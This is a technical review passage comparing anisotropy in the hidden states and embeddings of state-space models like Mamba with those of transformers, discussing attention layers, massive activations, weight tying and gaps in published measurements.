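State-space models such as Mamba replace self-attention with a fixed-size memory, the recurrent state, which they update at every token. They are otherwise built much like transformers, and each layer likewise adds its output to a hidden state at every position. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) uses this similarity to compare Mamba-1.4B with Pythia-1.4B, and FalconMamba-7B with Falcon-7B, on about 500,000 hidden states from educational web pages. In the transformers, a single direction accounted for a very large share of the variance. The variance was spread much more evenly in the state-space models, and their effective rank was higher in all but the final layers.

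Mamba and Pythia were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, and both predict the next token through a softmax. Skewed token frequencies and the form of the loss therefore cannot by themselves produce the dominant direction. Weight tying does not explain the difference either, because Mamba is the one that ties its weights.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also measured Jamba2-3B, which mixes Mamba layers with attention layers. After each attention layer, the top direction's share of the variance rose and the effective rank fell, and the following Mamba layers gradually reversed both changes. The paper also reports that IsoScore rose after attention layers, but this is probably a slip, since a higher IsoScore would mean more isotropy. Differences in data or tokenizer cannot explain the contrast between the two layer types, because both are in the same model. This contrast is the best evidence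 so far that attention layers concentrate variance in trained language models.

The comparison does not show that attention makes most tokens alike. If the sample included the first token of each text, massive activations could account for the transformers' dominant direction. Massive activations tend to accompany attention sinks, which a model without attention cannot have. Another of the paper's results is consistent with this explanation. Removing the leading directions made facts harder to read from the hidden states by about the same amount in both kinds of model, so the transformers' dominant direction seems to hold little specific information.

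Ben-Artzy and Schwartz did not report average cosines for this comparison. Those would show whether Mamba's hidden states also lack a mean shift. The hidden states may well have one, as word2vec and the recurrent layers of ELMo do.

*Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) reports a more extreme figure for the recurrent state of Mamba-130M. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, including cats and quantum mechanics, the states after the last token had an average cosine of 0.9999. However, the recurrent state is an internal memory that the layer must read out, filter and project before it adds anything to the hidden state, so it is not the counterpart of a transformer's hidden state. For the same ten sentences, averages of the model's token outputs had a mean cosine of 0.453.

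In another test, Wagh and Singh report 0.9966 for the same kind of averaged output and 0.984 for RoBERTa's. The test used 1,500 sentence pairs from a semantic similarity benchmark, in which many pairs have nearly the same meaning, so it does not measure the similarity of random sentences. Averaging over tokens also inflates cosines. If random tokens have a cosine of 0.2, the averages of two 20-token sentences have a cosine of about 0.83, because the unrelated parts mostly cancel. These figures cannot show whether Mamba is more or less anisotropic than a transformer.

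Wagh and Singh suggest that the states align because the memory fades slowly and every input enters it through the same learned projection. They have not tested this idea, and they examined only one small model. Still, the cosine similarity of 0.9999 shows that a network without self-attention can produce almost parallel vectors.

### Recent large models

For the largest open models, published measurements mostly cover the input embeddings. The mean vector of GPT-OSS-120B is long in absolute terms but short relative to its embeddings. The model has separate input and output embedding matrices, so weight tying cannot explain the mean vector's length, although *Kronecker Embeddings* lists it as a cause along with a large vocabulary and extensive training. Randomly initialized embeddings are nearly perpendicular, so too little training would leave their average cosine near zero. The average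 for SmolLM2-135M is 0.45, so something in training must have pushed its embeddings together, whereas the paper suggests that limited training has not yet pulled the tokens apart.

The survey of hidden states by Holmström and colleagues rules out a few more causes. All 21 of their models are highly anisotropic at mid-depth, although the families handle position differently. OPT adds a learned position vector to each input embedding, BLOOM lowers attention scores for distant tokens, and Qwen3 rotates queries and keys. Position embeddings may have produced the outliers in RoBERTa, but they cannot be a general cause of anisotropic middle layers. OPT and BLOOM use layer normalization with a bias, while Qwen3 uses RMS normalization without one, so the bias is not necessary for anisotropy either.

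Similarity within a text and similarity between texts can also change differently with depth in recent models. In Llama, the last tokens of different prompts hardly become more alike with depth. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* contrasts this with a 2025 study by Viswanathan and colleagues, in which the cosine similarity between tokens of the same prompt increased. One would expect this pattern if attention averages over each text without making different texts alike. In Pythia, the last tokens of different prompts are much more alike than in Llama, so they must share a component that depends little on the prompt.

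### Families without a clean test

Several model families still lack a comparison that changes only one factor. Weight tying is still the most obvious gap, and Kulkarni and colleagues did not vary it either.

Comparisons also rule out little for encoders trained to fill in masked words. Machina and Mercer knew of no isotropic example, but the well-studied ones, BERT and RoBERTa, both use weight tying, Adam, position embeddings and layer normalization with a bias, so their anisotropy is compatible with almost every explanation. In the newer EuroBERT, a token's frequency is only weakly linked to the movement of its embedding, which casts doubt on one frequency-based account but does not test the others.

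Published figures exist for the input embeddings of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are among the largest open models. Input embeddings are the vectors least likely to be anisotropic in an untied model, and comparable measurements of the two models' output embeddings and hidden states seem to be missing. Both models also send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, and no comparison here isolates the effect of that design.
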